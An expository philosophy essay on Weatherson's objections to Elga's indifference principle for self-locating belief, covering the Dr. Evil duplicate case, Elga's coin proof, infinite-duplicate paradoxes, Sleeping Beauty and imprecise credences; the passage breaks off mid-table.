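# Weatherson's objections to Elga's indifference principle for self-locating belief

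## The Dr. Evil case and Elga's argument for equal credence

An indifference principle is a rule for dividing confidence equally among possibilities when nothing favours one over another. Philosophers have long distrusted such rules because the general versions give contradictory answers. Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, gives the example of a person about to roll a die, who can count two possibilities (a one, or some other number) or six, and so give a one a probability of either 1/2 or 1/6. Adam Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defended a much narrower rule. It covers only people who are unsure who they are, or what time it is, because they know that their present state of mind occurs more than once in the history of their world. Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, replied that even this rule fails. The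 dispute also bears on what a person should do when someone threatens a copy of them.

Epistemologists measure confidence as *credence*, a degree of belief from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most credences concern what the world is like, but a *self-locating belief* concerns who, where or when the believer is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with an example from John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only then discovered that he himself was making it. David Lewis went further and imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and the other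 on the coldest, but do not know which of the two they are.

Lewis modelled this kind of ignorance by assigning credences to centred worlds. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. A *centred world* is a possible world with one individual and one time marked as "me, now", or formally, a triple of world, individual and time. Each of Lewis's gods is certain which possible world he inhabits but divides his credence between two centred worlds inside it.

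### The message to Dr. Evil

Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), an organisation that never issues false or misleading messages, sends him a letter saying that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its "skepticism lab". At every moment Dup has experiences indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the letter too. If Dup goes through the motions of deactivating the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

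Nobody can reach Dr. Evil on the moon, so the threat matters to the reader of the letter only if he might be Dup. He could reason that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in the state he is in, that he therefore cannot be sure which of them he is, and that his plans are not worth the risk of torture. Or he could stick to what he might have resolved before the letter came: that he is Dr. Evil, that he does not care what happens to any duplicates, and that a duplicate who also feels certain of being Dr. Evil is just unlucky.

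Elga endorses only the reasoning that leads Dr. Evil to surrender. Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but he knows that Dup seems to remember the same childhood. Elga assumes that Dr. Evil believes in duplication technology but not in technology for fabricating memories from scratch. His memories are therefore good evidence about what happened to Dr. Evil, but poor evidence that he is Dr. Evil.

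Elga takes a case with the same structure from Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that the two awakenings will feel exactly alike, because by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first. When he wakes at 1:00, he cannot conclude that it is 1:00 from the fact that he remembers no earlier awakening, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Elga compares him to someone who is sure that tickles are so unmemorable that they would forget one within five minutes. Such a person learns nothing about the last five minutes from failing to remember a tickle. O'Leary should therefore be unsure what time it is, and for the same reason Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is.

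### The principle

Being unsure is compatible with a credence of 0.9 or 0.3, so O'Leary's case does not yet yield equal credence. For that Elga needs a principle, and he states it in terms of *similar* centred worlds. Two centred worlds are similar when they meet both of these conditions:

- They belong to the same possible world, and so differ at most in which individual or which time carries the mark "me, now".
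- The marked individuals, at the marked times, are in subjectively indistinguishable states. They have the same apparent memories, for example, and experiences that feel just the same.

INDIFFERENCE is the principle that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". It implies that O'Leary should have credence 1/2 that it is 1:00 and 1/2 that it is 2:00, and that Dr. Evil should have credence 1/2 that he is Dr. Evil and 1/2 that he is Dup. If the PDF had made 99 duplicates, he should have credence 1/100 that he is any particular one of the hundred.

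The principle would be ridiculous if it were not restricted to centred worlds within a single possible world. Elga calls the unrestricted version ABSURD-CLAIM-THAT-I-DON'T-ENDORSE. Under this version, any two centred worlds that feel the same from inside deserve equal credence, even when they belong to different possible worlds. Unlike INDIFFERENCE, it would require an ordinary person at a desk to consider it just as likely that they are a brain in a vat, because there is a possible world in which such a brain has exactly their experiences.

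Suppose Dr. Evil has some doubts about the PDF and takes only two worlds seriously. He gives credence 0.7 to a world in which Dup exists and 0.3 to one in which the PDF is bluffing. INDIFFERENCE divides the 0.7 evenly, so he has credence 0.35 that he is Dr. Evil with a duplicate, 0.35 that he is Dup, and 0.3 that he is Dr. Evil without a duplicate. The absurd claim would instead assign 1/3 to each of the three predicaments. His credence that the PDF had made a duplicate would then have to be 2/3, however good or bad his reasons for trusting it.

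INDIFFERENCE still has sceptical consequences. Elga retells Hartry Field's story of a maintenance man who, while dusting some brains in vats, notices that they are all being fed experiences by a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains are in states just like his own, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is. Ordinarily a person can dismiss the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis as far-fetched even when they cannot rule it out. The maintenance man cannot dismiss it this way, because he already believes that the brains in front of him exist.

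Builes considers two duplicates in two indistinguishable rooms and remarks that a credence of 0.281 in being in the first room would be consistent but arbitrary. Many people will find that reason enough to choose exactly half. However, Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, uses the Dr. Evil story to bring out an awkward feature of such cases. When a person wakes without a clock and wonders what time it is, a biological process fixed the time of waking, and a sensible credence can reflect what is known about that process. No process puts a person in Dr. Evil's body rather than Dup's, and beyond the existence of both there are no physical facts for a credence to match. Elga's proof gets around this by introducing a coin, which does have a known chance, and tying the question "who am I?" to how the coin landed.

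### The proof

The proof concerns a man called Al, who knows the whole procedure in advance in each version of the story. In DUPLICATION, researchers copy Al and his environment while he sleeps. The next morning, Al and the duplicate wake in subjectively indistinguishable states. Elga wants to show that Al, on waking, should divide his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate.

TOSS AND DUPLICATION adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps, then duplicate him whatever the outcome. Since the toss doesn't affect the duplication, Al's credence about who he is should be the same as in DUPLICATION, so a conclusion about that credence in the coin case also applies to the original case. When Al wakes, he must consider four centred worlds: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), and tails and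 he is the duplicate (TD).

Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should have at that moment. Below, P(X) is Al's credence in X, and P(X | Y) is his credence in X supposing Y, which equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y).

1. P(heads) = 0.1. Al knew the chance before he went to sleep, and waking up tells him nothing about the toss.
2. P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1. On the supposition that he is Al, heads is still 10% likely, because the duplication goes the same way after heads as after tails.
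3. P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1. On the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, heads is again 10% likely.

The supposition in the third premise is odd, and Elga supports the premise with another story. In COMA, the researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but let only one person wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma; if it lands tails, the reverse happens. (Weatherson adds that the coma must be permanent, and suggests assuming that someone strangles the victim.) Whoever wakes in COMA can immediately say that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is exactly the supposition in premise 3. So on waking in COMA, Al should have the same credence in heads as he should have, on that supposition, in TOSS AND DUPLICATION.

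For readers who doubt the match, Elga gives an intermediate case. Both people wake, and after five minutes the researchers put one of them into a coma, chosen by the coin toss. The one who stays awake has clearly received the information after waking. Elga then shortens the delay to thirty seconds, and finally to nothing. The final credence in heads should stay the same as the delay shrinks, and with no delay the case is COMA.

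Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should be 0.1 when he wakes, as it was before he went to sleep, because he has "neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss outcome". Someone may object that Al remembers being Al, and should therefore infer that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that Al had trouble falling asleep because he knew that tails would put him in a coma, so if the objection were right, he should wake up and announce with relief, "I made it!" Worse, Al could see in advance that whoever woke up, after either result, ought to be confident of heads, even though the coin lands tails nine times in ten. Elga also rejects a compromise, which he credits to Jim Pryor, under which Al's memories of being Al still count as weak evidence and raise his credence in heads slightly above 0.1.

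The three premises determine Al's credence that he is Al. By premise 1, HA and HD together have credence 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for TA and TD. By premise 2, HA has one tenth of the combined credence in HA and TA, so TA has nine times the credence of HA. By premise 3, HA also has one tenth of the combined credence in HA and TD, so TD has nine times the credence of HA too. TA and TD therefore have equal credence, 0.45 each. HA has a ninth of 0.45, which is 0.05, and HD has the remaining 0.05. Al's total credence that he is Al is the sum of his credences in HA and TA, which is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

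*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) redoes the calculation and shows that the three premises lead to an even split for any chance of heads other than 0 or 1, not just 10%. The even split depends heavily on premise 3, as a comparison with uneven credences shows. Suppose Al trusts his memories to some extent and has credence 0.8 in being Al.

| | Even split | 0.8 in being Al |
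|---|---|---|
| Heads, and he is Al (HA) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Heads, and he is the duplicate (HD) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Tails, and he is Al (TA) | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Tails, and he is the duplicate (TD) | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Premise 1: credence in heads | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Premise 2: heads, given HA or TA | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Premise 3: heads, given HA or TD | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The lopsided credences satisfy premises 1 and 2, and so would a credence of 0.99 or 0.01 in being Al. Only premise 3 excludes them. Elga calls this premise the controversial one, and his critics focus on it. Azhar and colleagues dispute it but accept the other two. Weatherson also has doubts about premise 2, but he concentrates on COMA because an argument that established premise 3 would also support premise 2.

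The step from Al to everybody else is less contentious, and Weatherson agrees that if the principle holds for Al it holds generally. In real cases a person is unsure of many things besides who they are, so Elga picks any two similar centred worlds, A and D, and applies the coin argument to the person's credences given that one of the two is actual. If A and D are equally likely on that supposition, they are equally likely without it, because the two conditional credences come from dividing P(A) and P(D) by the same number. The same method works for uncertainty about what time it is, which covers O'Leary's case. Dr. Evil should therefore have credence one half that he is the man the PDF will torture. Elga concludes that he should surrender, but is uneasy about the "brain race" this might start between the two sides.

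### Dakota's coloured cells

Before his main objections, Weatherson raises a difficulty about the word "indistinguishable". In his example, Dr. Evil kidnaps an epistemology student named Dakota, duplicates her 999 times, numbers the resulting thousand Dakotas from 0 to 999, and puts each in a separate cell. The colours of the cells run gradually around the colour circle. Cell 0 is green, cell 250 blue, cell 500 red, and cell 750 yellow, and cell 999 is almost the same colour as cell 0. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart. One of the Dakotas, looking at bright green walls, learns all this and wonders which number she is.

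Each Dakota is similar to her neighbour in the sense INDIFFERENCE requires, so Dakotas 0 and 1 deserve equal credence, as do Dakotas 1 and 2, and so on all the way around. Since equality is transitive, every cell gets a credence of 1/1000. The student in a green cell would then have to think it slightly more likely than not that she is somewhere between cell 250 and cell 750, in the stretch that runs from blue through red to yellow. That is absurd, because she can see that her walls are green. If she sensibly gives the red cells no credence, her credence must drop somewhere between green and red, and wherever it drops, two indistinguishable neighbours get different credences.

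Deserving the same credence is transitive, but being indistinguishable apparently is not. Elga could respond by arguing that indistinguishability is transitive too. Philosophers widely hold that looking the same is not transitive, but Fara (2001) argues in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* that it is. If two things look the same and one of them looks red, then so does the other. Cell 0 does not look red, so on her account some pair of neighbouring cells between it and cell 500 must look different. Weatherson considers this view defensible, but it would commit Elga to another controversial position.

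Weatherson's own repair borrows a device from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It redefines similarity so that two predicaments in the same world are similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. If Dakota cannot tell apart cells that are five or fewer steps from each other, cell 10 is indistinguishable from cells 5 to 15, and cell 11 from cells 6 to 16. Only the first range includes cell 5, so cells 10 and 11 are not similar under the new definition. No other two cells are similar either, so Dakota is free to believe what she sees.

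A drawback of the new definition is that it also lets Dakota be far more confident that she is in cell 1 than in cell 2, though both would look to her just like the cell she is in. Builes's own version of the principle avoids this by requiring equal credence in any two positions in a world that are both compatible with the thinker's evidence. If Dakota is in cell 0 and her evidence leaves open only the cells within five steps of it, she should have credence 1/11 in each of those eleven cells and none in the rest. With either version, the case does little harm to the principle's most important application, because Dr. Evil and Dup are perfect duplicates. Whatever is indistinguishable from one is indistinguishable from the other, so they stay similar under the new definition.

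Weatherson's two main objections also apply to perfect duplicates. He argues that when there could be infinitely many duplicates, anyone who follows INDIFFERENCE has to give up rules of probability that are more plausible than INDIFFERENCE. He also argues that a person who cannot tell whether they are the original or the duplicate is ignorant, and that Elga treats this ignorance as if it were knowledge of a 50% probability.

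## The objection from infinitely many duplicates

Weatherson has to strengthen INDIFFERENCE before he can press this objection, because it compares only fully specific centred worlds. He illustrates the problem with Leslie, a scientist who has discovered an element, Bernoullium, and knows only that its half-life is between one and two nanoseconds. She is also in O'Leary's position, locked in the trunk of her car with two indistinguishable awakenings ahead of her. When she wakes, she should presumably have credence 1/2 that this is the first time. But a centred world specifies everything, including the exact half-life of Bernoullium. There are uncountably many possible half-lives and none seems more likely to Leslie than the rest, so she gives each of them credence 0. Every centred world then gets credence 0 too. Similar centred worlds therefore have equal credence whatever Leslie thinks about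 the time, so she would satisfy INDIFFERENCE even if she were certain, for no reason, that this is her second awakening.

Weatherson proposes two stronger principles:

- C-INDIFFERENCE: if two centred worlds are similar, and a person does not know that she is in neither, then her credence that she is in a given one of them, supposing that she is in one or the other, should be 1/2.
- P-INDIFFERENCE: two properties deserve equal credence if no world contains more than one individual with either property, every world that contains an individual with one also contains an individual with the other, and those two individuals always have indistinguishable experiences.

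C-INDIFFERENCE follows from INDIFFERENCE on three assumptions. The first is that INDIFFERENCE holds whatever a person's evidence is. The second is that rational people revise their credences by conditionalising, so that their new credence in a claim is their old credence in it given what they have learned. The third, which Weatherson admits is an idealisation, is that a person can always learn that they are in one of two centred worlds and nothing more. Elga comes close to C-INDIFFERENCE himself, since his general proof first establishes equal credence on the supposition that one of the two centred worlds is actual.

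C-INDIFFERENCE requires Leslie to have credence 1/2 that this is her first awakening given any exact half-life. The basic rules of probability do not turn this into a credence of 1/2 overall, because there are infinitely many possible half-lives. P-INDIFFERENCE does require 1/2 overall, because it compares "being at the first awakening" with "being at the second" directly. Weatherson thinks Elga should accept both principles. Otherwise Leslie could rationally be 90% confident that this is her first awakening, and then have to drop to 50% on deciding that the half-life is 1.415 nanoseconds. Dr. Evil could also easily escape the brain race, since somebody would only have to tell him about a new element without telling him its half-life.

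### Morgan's two numbers

Dr. Evil tells a woman named Morgan that he has been duplicating her faster and faster, and that there are now infinitely many of her. He has written a serial number in invisible ink on each one's left leg, with 0 for the original, 1 for the first duplicate, and so on. Morgan wonders what her number is.

INDIFFERENCE requires Morgan to have the same credence, for every serial number, that it is hers. That credence cannot be positive, however small. If it were one in a million, for example, her credences for the first million and one numbers would add up to more than 1. So it must be 0 for every number, which makes the total 0 even though Morgan is certain that she has one of the numbers. This breaks *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive options is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

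Nobody disputes additivity for finite lists, and Easwaran points out in *Why Countable Additivity?* that much of the orthodox mathematics of probability depends on the countable version. But the countable version has had notable opponents, including the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. He rejected it because it rules out Morgan's state of mind, in which one knows only that some quantity is a whole number and finds every whole number equally likely. Weatherson calls this a decent argument, so he does not rest his case on the serial numbers alone.

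Dr. Evil then says he has made every Morgan immortal. Every fifty years he wipes each Morgan's memories, returns her to the state she was in when he duplicated her, and writes the number of wipes, also in invisible ink, on her right leg. Every fifty-year stretch of every Morgan's life feels exactly the same. Let L be the number on Morgan's left leg and R the number on her right. She tries to work out the probability that L is at least as large as R.

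Suppose L is 57. Then L is at least R for the 58 values of R from 0 to 57, and smaller than R for infinitely many others. On this supposition, C-INDIFFERENCE gives every value of R the same credence, so each gets 0, and those 58 values together get 0. The same reasoning works for any other value of L.

Now suppose that R is 68. Only the 68 numbers from 0 to 67 make L too small, and infinitely many make it large enough, so Morgan's credence that L is at least R is 1. This works for any other value of R too. In symbols:

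- P(L ≥ R | L = l) = 0 for every number l.
- P(L ≥ R | R = r) = 1 for every number r.

Morgan knows that L has some value, which suggests that her credence should be 0 before she learns that value. But she also knows that R has some value, which suggests that her credence should be 1.

### The cost of giving up conglomerability

Both suggestions depend on *conglomerability*, the rule that if a claim has probability x given each of a set of exclusive and exhaustive cases, it has probability x. With finitely many cases, the rule follows from ordinary additivity. To show the rule's appeal, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) point out in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that it would be odd to be confident of sun tomorrow if it is cold, confident of sun if it is not cold, and yet confident that it won't be sunny.

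Morgan has not quite contradicted herself. Weatherson points out that treating the rule as valid for an infinite list of cases means accepting countable additivity, which Morgan has already given up. She can refuse both inferences and leave her credence that L is at least R undetermined, but then she has to give up a very natural way of reasoning. Weatherson finds that reasoning more plausible than INDIFFERENCE, and so calls the case "pretty good prima facie evidence" against Elga. A defender of Elga also loses the obvious route from C-INDIFFERENCE to P-INDIFFERENCE, because that route needs conglomerability to get from a credence of 1/2 conditional on each half-life to a credence of 1/2 overall.

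Elga had already accepted this consequence. Arntzenius and colleagues, including Elga, argue that reasonable credences need be neither countably additive nor conglomerable. Suppose that a lottery gives every positive whole number the same infinitesimal probability, and that the even numbers together have probability 1/2. Group the numbers as {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, with one odd and two even numbers in each group. The probability of an odd number is 1/3 given any one of the groups, but 1/2 overall. On this view Morgan's trouble comes from fair infinite lotteries in general, not from duplicates. Arntzenius and colleagues add that failures of conglomerability are extremely hard to avoid once there are uncountably many cases, even for people who keep countable additivity. That weakens the case for treating conglomerability as a basic law of reasoning, though it does not make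 Morgan's two answers any easier to accept.

Weatherson uses a dialogue between the sea monsters Charybdis and Scylla to consider whether the objection could be made decisive by showing that Morgan will lose money. Charybdis proposes to sell Morgan a bet that pays €1 if L is at least R. If she pays anything for it, say 40 cents, Dr. Evil tells her the value of L. Her credence in winning falls to 0, and she sells the bet back for 20 cents. If she won't pay anything, she buys the opposite bet, for which she should pay the full €1, and learns the value of R instead. That bet then looks worthless to her, and she sells it back at half price.

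Scylla doubts that this adds much. Morgan might refuse to pay for either bet when Dr. Evil offers them separately, but still take both if he offered them together. Even if she does lose money, that shows only that she made some mistake, not necessarily in her credences. Scylla's main reply is that too many people fail the test. Vann McGee proved that a clever enough bookmaker can inflict a sure loss on anyone who puts no upper limit on how good things could get and leaves infinitely many possibilities open, as Charybdis and Scylla also do.

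Arntzenius and colleagues reach a similar view using the example of the archangel Gabriel, who thinks that God is equally likely to pick any of infinitely many planets. Satan offers him one bet per planet. On the nth bet, Gabriel loses $2 if God picks planet n, and otherwise wins $1 divided by 2 to the power n. Each bet looks excellent, but together they guarantee a loss, since Gabriel must lose $2 on one of them and wins less than $1 in total on the others. If he chooses all his bets at once, he should not take the whole set. If Satan offers them one after another, Gabriel may lose money because he cannot bind himself to stop. Arntzenius and colleagues do not consider this irrational. Weatherson agrees that his own argument is persuasive but not conclusive. He suggests that Morgan could instead let her credence that L is at least R be a range rather than a single number.

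### Odysseus and the die

Weatherson designed his next case to block a natural defence of INDIFFERENCE, that Morgan's case is freakish and the principle is safe as long as nobody makes infinitely many duplicates. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he is about to roll a fair die. If it lands 6, he will torture Odysseus. If not, he will release him for now, make two duplicates of him as he was when he entered the room, tell them the same story, and roll again. If that roll is a 6, he will torture both duplicates. Otherwise he will make two duplicates of each and roll for the four of them, and so on. Each round goes faster than the last, so that infinitely many rounds take a finite time. If the die never lands 6, he will bring everybody back and torture them all, but the chance of that is 0.

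Someone hears this story and knows that he may be Odysseus or any of the duplicates. He can estimate his danger in two ways:

- The next roll decides his fate, and it has a 1/6 chance of landing 6. This is true whatever his serial number is, so his credence in torture should be 1/6.
- If there is only ever one Odysseus, Dr. Evil tortures him. If there are three, Dr. Evil tortures two of them, and INDIFFERENCE makes the credence in torture 2/3. With seven it is 4/7, with fifteen 8/15, and so on towards 1/2 but always above it. So his credence should be more than 1/2.

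Weatherson argues that Odysseus cannot combine INDIFFERENCE with the step from "more than 1/2 in every case" to "more than 1/2". He considers this worse than Morgan's predicament because "the merest possibility" of infinitely many duplicates is enough to cause it.

Weatherson works out what Odysseus should believe about his identity, for readers who still accept INDIFFERENCE. The original is number 1, the first two duplicates are numbers 2 and 3, and so on. If Odysseus learns that his number is below 8, his credence that he is the original should be 9/49. This is more than 1/7 because there may never have been any higher numbers. As the upper limit grows, his credence that he has any given number shrinks towards 0. Countable additivity fails again, even though the numbers are not equally likely. For example, given that he is either number 1 or number 2, his credence that he is number 1 is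 6/11.

A finite version of the case, in which Dr. Evil stops after two rounds and always tortures the second group, shows how much of this is due to infinity. Weatherson does not work through this version. Given that Odysseus is the original, a 6 on the first roll has credence 1/6, so "original, no 6" must be five times as likely as "original, 6". INDIFFERENCE then gives each duplicate the same credence as "original, no 6".

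| First roll | Who he is | Credence | Tortured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Original | 1/16 | Yes |
| Not 6 | Original | 5/16 | No |
| Not 6 | Duplicate 2 | 5/16 | Yes |
| Not 6 | Duplicate 3 | 5/16 | Yes |

If Odysseus counts by population size, his credence in torture is 1 if there is one Odysseus (credence 1/16) and 2/3 if there are three (credence 15/16), for a total of 11/16. If he counts by serial number, it is 1/6 if he is the original (credence 6/16) and 1 if he is a duplicate (credence 10/16), which also totals 11/16. The conflict disappears because the danger is no longer 1/6 for everybody, and it does not return in longer games. With ten rounds, Odysseus should have credence of about 0.40 that he is in the last group, if there is one, and his credence in torture is just over 1/2. The danger is 1/6 for every serial number only when the game has no limit and therefore no last group.

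A follower of INDIFFERENCE can also keep countable additivity in the unlimited game. Odysseus could match his credences about the number of Odysseuses to the chances (1/6 for one, 5/36 for three, 25/216 for seven, and so on) and divide each evenly among the people in that world. The credences for all the serial numbers then add up to 1, and his credence in torture is about 0.62 whichever way he counts. But his credence that he is the original is about 0.24, of which 0.167 (1/6) comes from the world where the first roll is a 6. So if he learns that he is the original, he should be about 69% confident that a fair die, which Dr. Evil has not yet rolled, will land 6.

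That is hard to believe. Weatherson excludes it by assuming that Odysseus's credence about the roll, conditional on his serial number, matches the chance. This extra premise is very plausible, but without it the case does not refute INDIFFERENCE.

### Restricting the principle to finite cases

Builes replies to a simplified version of Morgan's case, in which infinitely many duplicates occupy infinitely many indistinguishable rooms. He prefers to accept that countable additivity fails. He thinks there are independent reasons to doubt it, and he cannot see what credence other than 0 a person could reasonably have in being in the first room. He offers a fallback, Finite Center Indifference, for anyone who would rather keep countable additivity. If a world contains a finite number n of positions compatible with a person's evidence, then the person's credence in each, given that world, should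 be 1/n. The principle does not apply to worlds with infinitely many such positions.

This solves the problem for Morgan but not for Odysseus. Every world in which the die eventually lands 6 contains finitely many people, so the restricted principle still applies there and still yields 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and the rest. It exempts only the world where the die never lands 6, and the two estimates would still conflict if Dr. Evil ruled that world out altogether. Weatherson's remark about the merest possibility of infinitely many duplicates is therefore slightly misleading. The conflict arises because there is no upper limit on how many duplicates there might be, and the chances shrink more slowly than the population grows.

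A stricter limit would avoid Odysseus's problem. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a paper on whether people should be biased against the hypothesis that they are deceived, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues consider only cases with finitely many possible worlds and finitely many positions in each. The number of duplicates then has a maximum, so the problem cannot arise. But they adopt the limit to set the puzzles of infinity aside, and they call it an extreme idealisation.

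A defender of INDIFFERENCE still needs a reason why equal credence should be compulsory in finite cases but not in infinite ones. The usual reasons for equal credence apply to any number of cases. If it is arbitrary to favour one of two indistinguishable rooms, it is also arbitrary to favour one of infinitely many. Elga's coin argument compares two centred worlds at a time and does not depend on how many others there are, so if it works, it should work for any two Morgans. Builes also needs the unrestricted principle later in his paper, where his argument against the view that all possible universes exist appeals to uncountably many people with the same evidence. Accepting the breach of countable additivity is therefore the more consistent of his two replies.

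### Ross's result on Sleeping Beauty

Ross argues in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity* that a principle of indifference also underlies a conflict between countable additivity and a popular answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Thirders" hold that her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/3, and "halfers" that it should be 1/2.

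Ross considers every problem of this kind, with any random process and any number of awakenings. He argues that the standard reasons for the answer 1/3 also support the Generalised Thirder Principle, which requires Beauty's credence in each outcome to be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it occurs. Suppose that she wakes twice with chance 1/2, four times with chance 1/4, eight times with chance 1/8, and so on. The product is 1 for every outcome, so she must consider infinitely many outcomes equally likely, as Morgan does with her serial numbers, even though she wakes only finitely many times whatever happens. Odysseus's credences obey the same rule, with people in place of awakenings, so Weatherson's case already contained the conflict.

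The halfers' response to the Sleeping Beauty problem resembles the 69% confidence in a 6. David Lewis held that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and should rise to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday, even if the experimenters will not toss the coin until that night. Elga, a thirder, argued that her credence should be 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday, so he cannot easily reject the premise about chance that Odysseus's case requires.

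Weatherson (2013), in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*, agrees that the breach of countable additivity is a serious problem for the Generalised Thirder Principle. He also concedes that an argument for 1/3 that he had published in 2011, and that Ross had criticised, equivocated between different times on Sunday. But he denies that every argument for 1/3 leads to the general principle, and offers new arguments for two narrower claims:

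- Given that this is her first awakening, Beauty's credences should match the chances. If the toss takes place on Monday night, for example, then on the supposition that it is Monday a fair coin is still waiting for its toss.
- Given that this is her last awakening, her credences should also match the chances. Once the experiment is over, her credence in heads should be 1/2 again, and all she has learned about that awakening is that it was the last.

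In the original problem, these claims make heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday equally likely, so each gets a credence of 1/3. Weatherson then considers a version with three awakenings after tails. The general principle requires a credence of 1/4 in heads, but the two claims allow 1/5 in heads, 1/5 in tails-and-Monday, 2/5 in tails-and-Tuesday and 1/5 in tails-and-Wednesday.

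Thirders can use Weatherson's reply to Ross only if they give up INDIFFERENCE, so it does not help Elga. The three awakenings after tails are similar centred worlds, so INDIFFERENCE requires equal credence in them. Together with the claim about the first awakening, this again implies a credence of 1/4 in heads.

McCutcheon (2013), in *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings*, is not convinced that the conflict matters. It arises only if the expected number of awakenings is infinite, which cannot happen in the actual world or in any world where people face a reasonably steady risk of death. He also argues that in the remote worlds where it can happen, everyone has a problem, including halfers. Suppose that two teams have each secretly drawn a number from Ross's lottery, and Beauty must undergo as many unpleasant awakenings as the team she picks has drawn. After she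 picks, the judge offers to let her switch and serve half the other team's number. She has no reason to prefer either team, so she accepts. Then the first team reveals its number, and the judge lets her switch back if she serves twice that number. Any finite number is better than an infinite expectation, so she accepts again and ends up with double her original sentence.

McCutcheon concludes that rational credences should never make the expected number of awakenings infinite. This would also rule out Odysseus's predicament, since his expected number of duplicates is infinite. The two-round calculation supports McCutcheon to the extent that any upper limit removes the conflict. Dr. Evil, with one duplicate or even a million, can still divide his credence evenly without breaking any rule of probability, so Weatherson's case against doing so has to rest on his other objection, about ignorance.

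## Ignorance, ranges of credence and the disputed premise

### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson takes the terms of this objection from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A claim is *risky* for someone who does not know whether it is true but has good reason to give it one particular probability. A roulette player at a fair wheel has good reason to give each of the 37 slots a credence of 1/37. A claim is *uncertain* for someone who does not know whether it is true and has no such reason. Keynes's examples in 1937 included a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." The difference is a matter of degree. Keynes considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so.

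A claim can be risky even if the facts are already settled. If the roulette player looks away as the ball lands, the chance that it is in slot 18 is now either 0 or 1, but her credence should still be 1/37. Weatherson's objection to INDIFFERENCE is therefore that Dr. Evil has no good reason for any particular credence, not that it is already settled which man he is.

Weatherson thinks uncertainty is the default, and that people have to do some work before they may treat a claim as risky. Under traditional indifference principles, they can skip this work, because someone who knows nothing for or against a claim gives it a credence of 1/2 and can then bet accordingly. Weatherson thinks this violates the rule "garbage in, garbage out", because ignorance goes in and a guide to action comes out. INDIFFERENCE is a more careful principle, but he thinks it has the same fault.

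Elga could reply that Dr. Evil is far from ignorant, since he knows there are exactly two candidates and that he can't observe anything that would tell them apart. But the roulette player knows not only that the slots look alike, but also that spinning a balanced wheel sends the ball into each slot about equally often. As Adlam observed, no similar process puts a person in Dr. Evil's body rather than Dup's.

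The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses two coins to show that a precise credence may not reflect how much evidence someone has. One person has watched a hundred tosses of a coin that she knows to be fair. Another is about to toss a coin that may be biased either way and that she has never seen land. If both must choose a precise credence in heads, both will presumably choose 1/2, although only the first has much evidence for it. A defender of precise credences can reply that the second person's credence will move further when she sees a toss. But their shared credence of 1/2 cannot explain why someone might prefer to bet on the fair coin.

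### Symmetry without one half

Weatherson instead represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The set is like a committee whose members each have precise credences. The members all give a risky claim the same number but disagree about an uncertain one, and the person's credence in the uncertain claim is the range of their answers. When the person learns something, each member conditionalises on it separately.

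Dr. Evil could then have a credence range of 0.2 to 0.8 for being Dr. Evil, and the same range for being Dup. Weatherson also mentions 0.4 to 0.6 and 0 to 1, and does not choose among the three. With any of these ranges, Dr. Evil treats the two possibilities alike but still violates INDIFFERENCE, because he does not give each exactly 0.5.

With more than two candidates, equal ranges are not enough for equal treatment, as a referee pointed out to Weatherson. Suppose there are three duplicates, A, B and C, and a committee of three:

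| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second member | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Third member | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

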